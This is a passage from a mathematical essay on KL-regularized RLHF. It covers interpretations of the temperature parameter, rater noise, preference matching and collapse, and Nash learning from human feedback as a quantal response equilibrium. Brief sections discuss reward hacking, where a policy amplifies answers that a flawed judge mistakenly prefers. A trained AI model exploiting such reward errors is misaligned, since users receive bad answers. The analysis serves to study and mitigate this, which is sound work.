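Other kinds of limited search give other distributions. An agent that draws three answers and keeps the best (best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 3$) does about as much work as the rejection sampler at $\tau = 1$, but it picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.39 and 0.13. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that for a fixed $n$, best-of-$n$ has no general guarantee of approximating the exponential policy. Randomizing the number of draws can bring it very close to that policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that if reward is an answer's percentile among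 the reference's answers, sampling with a Poisson-distributed number of draws has at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the exponential policy. So the exponential policy approximates some limited searches well, but limited search alone does not imply it.

### Why random noise and an entropy cost give the same choices

Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence splits the penalty in two:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y).$$

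The entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, so the last term rewards spreading them. The non-uniform reference adds a bonus of $\tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to each answer's reward. This bonus is never positive, but it reduces the reward least for answers that are common under the reference. At $\tau = 1$ the adjusted rewards of A, B and C are 0.39, −0.20 and −0.69. At $\tau = 10$ the bonus favors C over A by 9.2, far more than A's lead of 2 in reward.

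Consider someone who has no entropy penalty but misjudges each option. This person adds Gumbel noise, multiplied by $\tau$, to each adjusted reward, $r + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and picks the option with the highest total. By the logit rule, the choice probabilities are proportional to $e^{(r + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}})/\tau}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$. We therefore cannot distinguish this person from the one with the entropy penalty by observing their choices.

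Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, explain the coincidence through the noise on the chosen option. An option with a low adjusted reward is chosen only when its noise is high. In the example at $\tau = 1$, the noise on C averages 2.30 when C is chosen, and the noise on A averages 1.21 when A is chosen. In general, the average is $-\log \pi(y)$ plus a constant of 0.58. Averaged over all choices, this gives the entropy plus 0.58, so the noisy chooser's expected payoff includes the same entropy term that is written into the other chooser's objective. Fosgerau and colleagues extend this result beyond Gumbel noise. Every random utility model in their class corresponds to some generalized entropy, and probit noise has a different one from logit.

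The reference policy is necessary in language because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. With an entropy bonus alone, at $\tau = 1$, a thousand meaningless strings with reward 0 would together be 135 times as likely as a single answer with reward 2. A reference policy that almost never produces those strings prevents this.

The reference policy can also correct the plain logit rule's handling of near-duplicates. Suppose a poem and an essay have equal rewards and the reference gives each a probability of one half. If a slightly altered, equally rewarded copy of the poem is added and the reference divides the poem's half between the two versions, the essay keeps its half under $\pi^*$, whereas the plain logit rule would cut it to a third.

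### When the prior is itself optimal

In the theory of rational inattention, choices are random because finding out what the options are worth is costly. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study a person who can ask any questions before choosing but pays for each reduction in uncertainty. The cost is proportional to the mutual information between the payoffs and the choice, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed. Writing $\tau$ for the unit cost of information and $v$ for the actual payoffs, they prove that the best strategy picks option $y$ with probability

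$$P(y \mid v) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{v(y)/\tau}}{\sum_k p_0(k)\,e^{v(k)/\tau}}.$$

This looks like $\pi^*$, but $p_0(y)$ is the rate at which the person chooses $y$, averaged across all the payoffs that might occur. The person also optimizes this rate. A language model's reference policy, however, comes from earlier training, and the penalty applies even where that policy is a poor starting point.

In the example, a rationally inattentive person who already knows that the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 has nothing to learn, so they incur no information penalty and always pick A. The KL-regularized policy still picks C 18% of the time at $\tau = 1$. If the rewards are instead equally likely to be 2, 1, 0 or 0, 1, 2, the inattentive person at $\tau = 1$ never picks the safe option B and picks the better of A and C 88% of the time. The KL-regularized policy, with its fixed reference, picks B 29% of the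 time when the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 17% of the time when they are 0, 1, 2.

A developer can move toward the inattentive person's behavior by repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest trained policy. Three rounds at $\tau = 1$ with the same rewards multiply the original reference by $e^{3r}$, which raises A to 93%, and further rounds bring it to 100%, so the penalty has a lasting effect only if the reference stays fixed.

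One intermediate model, in Engh's (2025) *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a pull toward characteristics that are common in the environment, which is strongest when options are hard to identify. A person who chooses this way sometimes ends up with an inferior outcome just because it is common, much as a trained policy keeps some of the reference policy's common but mediocre answers.

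### What each reading implies for τ

If $\tau$ describes limited computation, one could calculate it from a search budget. In the example, an average of 2.65 draws means $\tau = 1$, and four draws mean $\tau = 0.5$. Faster hardware should then lower $\tau$. Ziegler and colleagues instead chose $\tau$ by task or to hit a target divergence. A model trained with a small $\tau$ also uses no more computation per token than one trained with a large $\tau$, because neither searches through rejected drafts when it answers.

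Computation does matter during training. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies algorithms that can access a language model only by sampling from it. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or to $e^{R/\tau}$ if that is smaller, where $R$ is the maximum reward. The largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is also the average number of draws in the rejection sampler. But the paper takes $\tau$ as given and derives the computation it requires, whereas under the limited-computation reading the budget must determine $\tau$.

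Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, propose treating the reference as a prior, $e^{r/\tau}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They argue that pure reward maximization collapses the policy onto a single answer, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. They also note that methods that fit a target distribution without maximizing reward can work about as well, while maximizing reward without the divergence term leads to collapse. From this they infer that the divergence term is the important part of the objective.

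Rejection sampling illustrates the Bayesian reading, because the accepted answers are draws from the prior, conditional on having passed a test. However, a true likelihood would leave no free parameter $\tau$. Two independent pieces of evidence, each contributing a factor of $e^r$, combine to $e^{2r}$, which has the same effect as halving $\tau$. In RLHF, collecting twice as many comparisons makes the estimate of $r$ more accurate but does not double the differences in reward between answers. Fan (2026) accordingly calls $e^{r/\tau}$ a pseudo-likelihood in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view so far offers little guidance on settings such as $\tau$.

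They also mention that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which their view does not yet explain. The formula for $\pi^*$ produces this relation if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The gain in reward is then $s^2/\tau$ and the divergence is $s^2/(2\tau^2)$, so the gain equals $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Because this follows from the formula alone, it is not evidence for any one reading over the others.

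When $\tau$ serves as a safeguard against errors in the reward, it should be higher the less the developer trusts the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that rarely gives bad answers and a judge that mistakenly prefers them. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers are bad and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones. The regularized policy then gives bad answers 2.7% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 60% at $\tau = 0.2$ and 99.6% at $\tau = 0.1$. A sample of the reference policy's answers would seldom reveal the judge's mistake.

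In this case, the readings lead to different choices of $\tau$ if the developer buys faster computers but keeps the same judge. Under the limited-computation reading, the developer should lower $\tau$, which here fills the output with bad answers. Under the safeguard reading, $\tau$ should stay the same until the judge improves. Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound the loss from a flawed reward by the product of $1/(2\tau)$, the variance of the reward's error, and a coverage factor. If the developer checks the reward on answers from the reference, this factor is at least the largest value of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The ratio that gives the number of draws in a search therefore also limits how much a rare error can grow.

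Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the idea of caution exact by proving that maximizing the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The adversary can lower the reward of any option, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The penalty is smaller for options that the prior rarely picks. In the example at $\tau = 1$, the adversary takes 0.97 from A and adds 1.03 to C, so that every answer ends up worth 1.03 and the agent gains nothing by shifting its choices. A larger $\tau$ makes the adversary stronger. This model suits a developer who expects the worst reward errors among unusual answers, although real errors need not follow the pattern this penalty implies.

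The policy's distance from the reference may matter more as a safeguard than the penalty that enforces it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit KL penalty yielded more learned reward at a given divergence than training without one, but no more true reward. Stopping training early at the same divergence worked just as well. A developer can therefore set a KL budget directly and test the resulting answers with people. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) formulates RLHF with a KL budget, where $\tau$ is the multiplier that enforces it.

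### Does the label fit?

The shared formula is weak evidence that a policy is boundedly rational, because almost any policy can satisfy it. Any $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference is exactly optimal if the reward is defined as $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Ortega and colleagues also note that one can always construct an objective that a given policy maximizes. The description is informative only if the reward comes from something other than the policy itself. In RLHF it comes from the raters' comparisons, so it is informative to say that the ideal policy chooses like an agent that searches the reference's answers and stops early.

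The behavior has a different cause, though. Ortega and colleagues' agent tries to maximize utility alone and runs out of resources, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off between utility and cost. They exclude deliberate trade-offs because reasoning about how much to reason would itself use resources, which the agent would then have to reason about, and so on without end. In RLHF the developer writes the trade-off into the objective, so an optimizer with unlimited computing power would still return $\pi^*$, which answers C 18% of the time. The limits of real training make the policy fall short of $\pi^*$. Ortega and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how their information cost relates to ordinary measures of computation such as time and memory.

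"Boundedly rational" therefore describes the policy's choice pattern fairly but is misleading about how the model produces it. The term applies literally to a system that samples several answers to a user's question and accepts one under a limited budget. It can also apply to the developer, if bounded rationality includes limited knowledge. Ortega and colleagues count uncertainty about one's model among the possible sources of an information constraint, and Zeng and colleagues give aversion to ambiguity as an alternative to limited processing capacity. In this wider sense, the answers that go to C are part of the loss the developer accepts because it does not know where the reward model is wrong.

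## What happens when noisy raters train a policy that is itself noisy?

With enough comparisons, raters' mistakes in individual labels average out, so the policy doesn't repeat them on top of its own. The mistakes do have the lasting effect of shrinking the gaps between rewards. The weight on the KL penalty can offset that shrinkage or overcorrect for it.

### Only the ratio matters

If all raters follow Bradley-Terry with the same precision $\lambda$, a perfect fit gives $r = \lambda u$ plus a constant. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

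$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda u(y)/\tau}.$$

The trained policy depends on the precision $\lambda$ and the penalty weight $\tau$ only through the ratio $\lambda/\tau$. In the running example, A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| $\lambda$ | $\tau$ | $\lambda/\tau$ | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
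| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |

Halving the raters' precision has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\tau$. A policy can also be far more consistent than its raters. At $\lambda = 1$, raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the policy's odds of choosing A over B, divided by the reference policy's odds, are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. This happens because many noisy comparisons together give a precise estimate of the gap between A and B, and a small $\tau$ magnifies that gap.

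A developer who finds by trial that $\tau = 1$ works well has found a good value of $\lambda/\tau$. Suppose the next dataset comes from more careful raters with the same values, who prefer A to B 88% of the time. Their precision is 2, so keeping $\tau = 1$ would raise A's share from 53% to 80%. Setting $\tau = 2$ restores the old policy. Ziegler and colleagues use two practices that each make this correction automatically. Rescaling rewards to variance 1 removes any precision that all raters share. Holding the KL divergence at a target fixes $\lambda/\tau$, because the divergence rises with that ratio.

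Neither habit helps when precision varies within a dataset. Suppose raters have precision 2 on coding prompts and 0.5 on poetry prompts, with the same utilities as in the example for both. With $\tau = 1$ throughout, the policy gives the best answer 80% of the time for code and 35% for poetry. Given enough comparisons, the developer knows the poetry gaps as well as the coding gaps, so the raters' inconsistency is not a good reason to move the policy less on poetry. Rescaling each kind of prompt separately would fix this example, but it would also erase any real difference between the two kinds in how much the choice of answer matters.

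### From coin flips to certainty

As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the labels become coin flips, the reward gaps vanish and the policy approaches the reference policy. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the policy maximizes reward among the answers the reference can give. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same two limits by varying the weight on the reward.

The upper limit causes more trouble in practice. Let $p$ be the rate at which raters prefer $y$ to $y'$. The reward gap is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the policy's odds are

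$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

With a heavy penalty, $\tau = 10$, and a reference that splits evenly between the two answers, the policy gives $y$ 61% of the time if raters prefer it 99% of the time. That rises to 72% if raters prefer $y$ 99.99% of the time, and to 100% if they always prefer it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when raters are unanimous the reward gap is infinite, so the losing answer gets probability zero whatever the value of $\tau$. Even when raters are not unanimous, the log-odds scale puts great weight on near-certain preferences. A rise from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much reward as a rise from 50% to 73%.

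This can happen even when raters make errors, because small samples can make them look error-free. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favor it 51% of the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. A reward model that fitted every pair separately would therefore produce infinite reward gaps throughout the dataset.

In practice, reward models don't fit the preference labels exactly, because one network has to score all the answers and developers limit how closely it fits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues credit this underfitting with keeping the final policy near its reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. In one of their experiments, the dataset held a single comparison for each pair of three answers, and the results formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving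 the top answer at every $\tau$ they tried. Raheja and Pochhi attribute DPO's overfitting to its KL constraint holding only at the optimum and not during training, but when the labels are unanimous, the optimum itself doesn't depend on the reference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability. An answer's score is the average rate at which raters prefer it to answers from some fixed policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the solution as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the exponential of this score divided by $\tau$, rescaled to sum to 1. If there are two answers, all raters prefer the same one, and both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the fixed policy give each answer probability 1/2, then the preferred answer scores 3/4 and the other 1/4, because an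 answer compared with itself counts as a tie, worth 1/2. The preferred answer then gets probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$.

Under IPO, the raters' precision and the penalty weight no longer cancel. In the running example at $\tau = 1$, with the reference as the fixed policy, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to infinity raises A's share only from 26% to 29%, whereas the standard objective would raise it from 53% to 100%. But when raters make no errors, IPO's scores depend only on the ranking of the answers, so a large gap in utility has the same effect as a small one.

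One can also keep the reward and change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence to the penalty, which makes an answer's probability relative to the reference grow roughly linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In one of the paper's examples, ten comparisons happen to favor the wrong reward function. For every $\tau$ up to about 0.2, DPO then gives the bad answer much more often than the chi-squared method.

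### Preference matching and preference collapse

Somewhere between the coin flip and certainty, the policy could divide its answers in the same proportions as the raters divide their choices. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose this as the goal of training. They call a policy preference matching if

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_k e^{r(k)}}.$$

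The matching policy chooses between any two answers with the same odds as Bradley-Terry raters. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the matching policy is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), while the KL-regularized policy at $\tau = 1$ is (0.53, 0.29, 0.18).

The formula for the policy's odds distorts raters' preferences in two ways. First, the exponent $1/\tau$ exaggerates them when $\tau$ is below 1. With an even reference and $\tau = 0.1$, a 70-to-30 preference becomes 99.98 to 0.02. Second, the reference's own odds shift the result. Suppose raters prefer an answer recommending tea to one recommending coffee by 70 to 30, but the reference gives the coffee answer 99 times as often as the tea answer. At $\tau = 1$, the trained policy picks tea over coffee only 2.3% of the time. If the reference instead gives the tea answer 99 times as often, the policy picks coffee 0.4% of the time, although 30% of raters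 prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. Neither a perfectly accurate reward model nor replacing KL with another $f$-divergence prevents it. They looked for it by drawing pairs of answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The reference model's relative probabilities for each pair were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted choice rates were spread widely in between.

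They suspect length is the reason. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so it falls roughly exponentially with length, and the odds between two answers of different lengths are extreme. This makes the evidence for lost viewpoints weaker than it looks. There are thousands of ways to recommend tea, so a policy might recommend it half the time even if each wording is far less probable than a terse "Coffee".

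To find a penalty that produces matching, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function $R(\pi(y))$ to each answer's reward. At the optimum, $r + R + \pi R'$ must be equal for all answers. Matching requires $r = \log \pi$ plus a constant, so $R + \pi R'$ must equal $-\log \pi$ plus a constant. The solution is $R = -\log \pi$, up to terms that don't affect the optimum. Its average is the entropy, so the new objective is

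$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi).$$

This is the standard objective with $\tau = 1$ and a uniform reference. It has no weight to tune.

The uniform reference brings back the problem of meaningless strings. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens a model is undecided between. Training OPT-1.3B, another small open model, with the entropy objective gave a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. One Llama output repeated "thank" over and over. They therefore used the entropy term only where the reference's probability exceeds a threshold, and kept the usual KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, the policy then matches preferences among the answers above the threshold. Practically no full-length answer has a probability above the thresholds they tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens.

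They evaluated the result on prompts from a public comparison dataset. For each prompt, they generated two answers and measured the KL divergence between the policy's split between those answers and the split the reward model predicted.

| Model and setting | Method | Matching divergence | Perplexity | Length (tokens) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, $\tau = 1$ | Standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
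| Llama-2-7B, $\tau = 1$ | Matching, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, $\tau = 0.1$ | Standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, $\tau = 0.1$ | Matching, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 30% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but neither policy came close to matching. A policy that is certain of an answer which the reward model expects to win only 21% of the time would score 1.57. Answers also became more than twice as long. Entropy fell, although the new term rewards it. (The entropy figures look like averages per token, in which case the total for a whole answer rose with its length.)

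For the OPT result, Xiao and colleagues divided the rewards by $\tau$ before computing the target, on the theory that $\tau$ can correct a badly calibrated reward model. At $\tau = 0.1$, this turns a predicted 60-to-40 preference into a target of 98 to 2. The policy moved closer to that target, but not necessarily closer to the raters' own odds. No people judged the outputs in either experiment.

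Replacing the reward with a game between two policies cannot guarantee a match with the target policy either. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games without a KL penalty whose payoffs are a function of the raters' preference rates. They prove that no smooth function that a model could learn from comparisons ensures a unique equilibrium equal to the target policy, even if the raters follow Bradley-Terry. When the payoff is the preference rate itself, matching fails because one answer beats all the others, so the best strategy is to always give that answer.

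### The reward model as a probability distribution

Matching looks more natural if raters' choices come from a distribution. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that a rater has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over answers and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p^*(y)/(p^*(y) + p^*(y'))$. This is Luce's rule with weights that sum to 1. Reward training then recovers $r = \log p^*$ plus a constant, so exponentiating and rescaling the rewards gives $p^*$. On this reading, fitting a reward model is density estimation, the statistical task of inferring a distribution from data, and a developer could use $p^*$ as the policy without reinforcement learning.

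Dumoulin and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose preferences had two peaks on the interval from −10 to 10. After 32,768 comparisons of random points, a small neural network reproduced both peaks.

With a KL penalty the result is instead

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^*(y)^{1/\tau},$$

which is the $\lambda/\tau$ formula again, since $p^* \propto e^{\lambda u}$. DPO has the same optimum, and in simulations with $\tau$ at 1, 4 and 16 it behaved as the formula predicts. Under Luce's rule, then, the trained policy is a compromise between the rater's distribution and the reference. But Dumoulin and colleagues describe another assumption under which DPO recovers $p^*$ exactly: the rater judges how far each answer improves on the reference, so that the choice depends on $p^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both assumptions can produce identical choices, with a different $p^*$ in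 each case. The comparisons cannot show whether the KL penalty has distorted the rater's distribution or recovered it.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) builds a theory of training on the first assumption. It assumes there is a target language model, and that the odds of preferring one answer to another are the target's odds raised to a power $\gamma$. According to the paper, the standard objective has no sensible limit as data accumulates, because a regularizer should fade as evidence grows, but without one the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt. Adding an entropy term to the objective solves this, and the paper proves that the policy's divergence from the target then shrinks in proportion to one over the number of comparisons.

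However, the target depends on $\gamma$, which the developer has to choose. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, the target is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) if $\gamma = 1$ and (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) if $\gamma = 0.5$. Both values of $\gamma$ predict the same comparisons. The proof guarantees convergence to whichever target the developer assumed, so $\gamma$ raises the same difficulty as $\tau$.

Treating preference as a distribution over texts also produces odd raters. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a simulated rater. Under Luce's rule, it chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time, although it had learned to write only long ones, because every additional token lowers a sentence's probability. Using the average probability per token (a geometric mean) reduced this to 5%. The probability that a person would write a particular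 text is thus a poor guide to how much they like it. Like the logit rule, the matching policy also has a problem with near-duplicates, since it gives a recommendation more often when there are more ways to word it.

Density estimation is also hard with so few labels. In the same language experiment, about 33,000 comparisons had to cover sequences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that two decades of research had not produced a way to learn flexible densities from such data, and offers a new method based on the gradient of the log density. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that steering a pretrained model may not require learning the whole distribution. They also warn against assuming that all the comparisons come from a single rater. When they pooled simulated choices from one rater who loved iced coffee and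 another who loved hot coffee, the model learned to serve lukewarm coffee.

### Should a policy copy its raters' errors?

Suppose raters compare a correct date with a wrong one, and 80% pick the correct date. A preference-matching policy that chooses between those two answers would give 20% of users the wrong date. Collecting more labels would only make it match that rate more closely.

In the running example, where the answers have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the matching policy gives the worst answer 19% of the time if the raters have precision 0.5, 9% if they have precision 1, and 0.2% if they have precision 3. Raters who were hurried, and therefore less precise, would make the product worse for users even though their values and the best answer stayed the same. If the noise is error, the developer should use the comparisons to find the best answer and then favor it as strongly as its trust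 in the reward model justifies.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) measures the two aims separately. Temperature-zero regret is the loss from giving the answer that the learned reward ranks highest, and it is zero when that answer is the best one. KL-regularized regret is zero only when the policy's whole distribution is correct. A reward model that doubles every gap between rewards has KL-regularized regret but no temperature-zero regret. An error in the scale of the rewards, including one caused by misjudging $\lambda$, therefore matters only to a developer who wants the exact proportions.

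Matching makes more sense when the noise reflects differences in taste, and Xiao and colleagues propose it only for prompts that have no single correct answer. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. If a model recommends the vegan dish in 20% of its replies, the chain has to ask many times to learn the split, though a single reply could state it. Matching also doesn't please the most users, as the earlier choice between brief and detailed answers showed. Its advantages are variety and fairness, which may justify these drawbacks when someone wants a range of ideas or a simulated survey.

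Even then, the observed proportions are the right target only if they contain no error. If a fifth of the labels are random clicks, a true 90-to-10 split in preferences appears as 82 to 18, and a policy that matches the labels gives the minority's answer nearly twice as often as it should. No single value of $\tau$ corrects this for every split. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, recovering the 90-to-10 split requires $\tau = 0.69$, but a true split of 70 to 30 appears as 66 to 34 and requires $\tau = 0.78$.

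## Is the solution of a regularized preference game a quantal response equilibrium?

Shi and colleagues studied games with no KL penalty, where the best strategy was to always give the answer that beat all the others, if there was one. With a penalty, both players spread their choices across answers. The formula for this noisy play is close to the quantal response equilibrium, which economists have used since the 1990s to describe how people behave in experiments. The two are identical if the reference policy is uniform. A language model's reference policy is far from uniform, so they match only if we change the game's payoffs.

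### Nash equilibrium and its noisy version

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a higher expected payoff by changing strategy, which may be random, while the others keep theirs. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) uses a congestion game as an illustration. In one version, two people independently choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5, and location 1 pays 1.2 minus the probability that the other person goes there. If both go to location 1 with probability 0.7, the two locations pay the same and neither can gain by switching. This is the only Nash equilibrium in which both use the same strategy.

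Such an equilibrium requires people to notice arbitrarily small differences in payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let them make mistakes instead, with costly mistakes less likely than cheap ones. In the logit version, player $i$ picks option $a$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i(a,\,\pi_{-i})}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_i(k,\,\pi_{-i})}},$$

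where $U_i(a, \pi_{-i})$ is the expected payoff of $a$ when the others play $\pi_{-i}$, and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. This is the logit rule again, except that the payoffs now depend on what the other players do, and their choices follow the same rule. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of strategies that satisfies all these equations at once, a fixed point of the noisy responses.

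In the congestion game, the probability $p$ of choosing location 1 must satisfy $p = \sigma(\lambda(0.7 - p))$. The solution is 0.54 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.64 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.69 at $\lambda = 100$. Players' choices depend on their beliefs as well as their noise. A player with $\lambda = 10$ who wrongly expected the other to flip a coin would choose location 1 88% of the time. In a QRE, each player correctly anticipates how noisy the others' play is.

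McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. A game can have more than one QRE. Suppose two friends choose between two doors and each get 1 point if their choices match. At $\lambda = 4$, this game has three equilibria in which both friends choose the left door with the same probability, which can be 2%, 50% or 98%.

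### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues brought equilibrium into preference training in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model doesn't have to score each answer separately. In a test on summaries, it agreed with human raters slightly more often than a reward model of the same size (78% against 76%).

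Without a score, an answer is only good relative to some alternative. The method therefore sets two policies against each other. Each answers the prompt, and each policy's payoff is the rate at which raters prefer its answer. Write

$$P(y \succ \pi') = \sum_{y'} \pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y'), \qquad P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ \pi')$$

for the win rate of one answer, and of a whole policy, against $\pi'$. Two identical answers count as a tie, worth 1/2 to each side. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

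Maximizing win rate differs from maximizing reward even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose three answers have rewards 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy can give the second answer only if it gives the first twice as often. Mixing those two gives an average reward of 0.73, above the third answer's 0.69. But raters prefer the third answer to the mixture 50.5% of the time, because the second answer's high reward raises the average in full, while its probability of winning a comparison cannot exceed 1. Munos and colleagues use this example to show that the two aims can conflict once something restricts the policy, and a KL penalty is a soft restriction.

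The regularized preference game adds such a penalty for each player:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi', \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each player loses by its own departure from the reference and gains by its opponent's, which keeps the total at 1.

### Deriving the equilibrium

Hold the opponent $\pi'$ fixed. Its penalty is then a constant, and the first player has to maximize

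$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the standard alignment objective with the win rate $P(y \succ \pi')$ in place of the reward $r(y)$, so its solution is already known: $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi')/\tau}$. The second player faces the same problem with the roles swapped. If both play the same policy, it must be the best reply to itself, which gives

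$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad \pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{P\pi/\tau}.$$

This formula, unlike the one for $\pi^*$, has the unknown policy on both sides. An answer's score falls if the policy shifts toward answers that beat it, so one has to solve for all the probabilities together.

Only one policy solves it, however small $\tau$ is. To see why, suppose that $\pi$ and $\rho$ both do. Taking logarithms of the two equations and subtracting gives

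$$\tau\big(\log \pi(y) - \log \rho(y)\big) = P(y \succ \pi) - P(y \succ \rho) + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer. Multiply both sides by $d(y) = \pi(y) - \rho(y)$ and add up over the answers. The constant disappears because the differences $d(y)$ sum to zero, and what remains is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi)\big) = \sum_{y, y'} d(y)\,d(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

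On the right, $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ multiply the same product $d(y)\,d(y')$ and add up to 1. The sum is therefore half the square of $\sum_y d(y)$, which is zero. Both divergences on the left must then be zero, so $\pi = \rho$. Munos and colleagues do a similar calculation for both players at once, which also rules out equilibria where their policies differ. The friends with the two doors have several equilibria because they gain together, whereas in the preference game one player's gain is the other's loss.

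### When it is a QRE

If the reference gives every answer the same probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant and drops out. The equation becomes $\pi(y) \propto e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$, which is a logit QRE in which both players have precision $1/\tau$. (The symbol $\lambda$ keeps its meaning of rater precision from here on.)

If the reference is not uniform, one can move it into the exponent:

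$$\pi(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\tau}\right).$$

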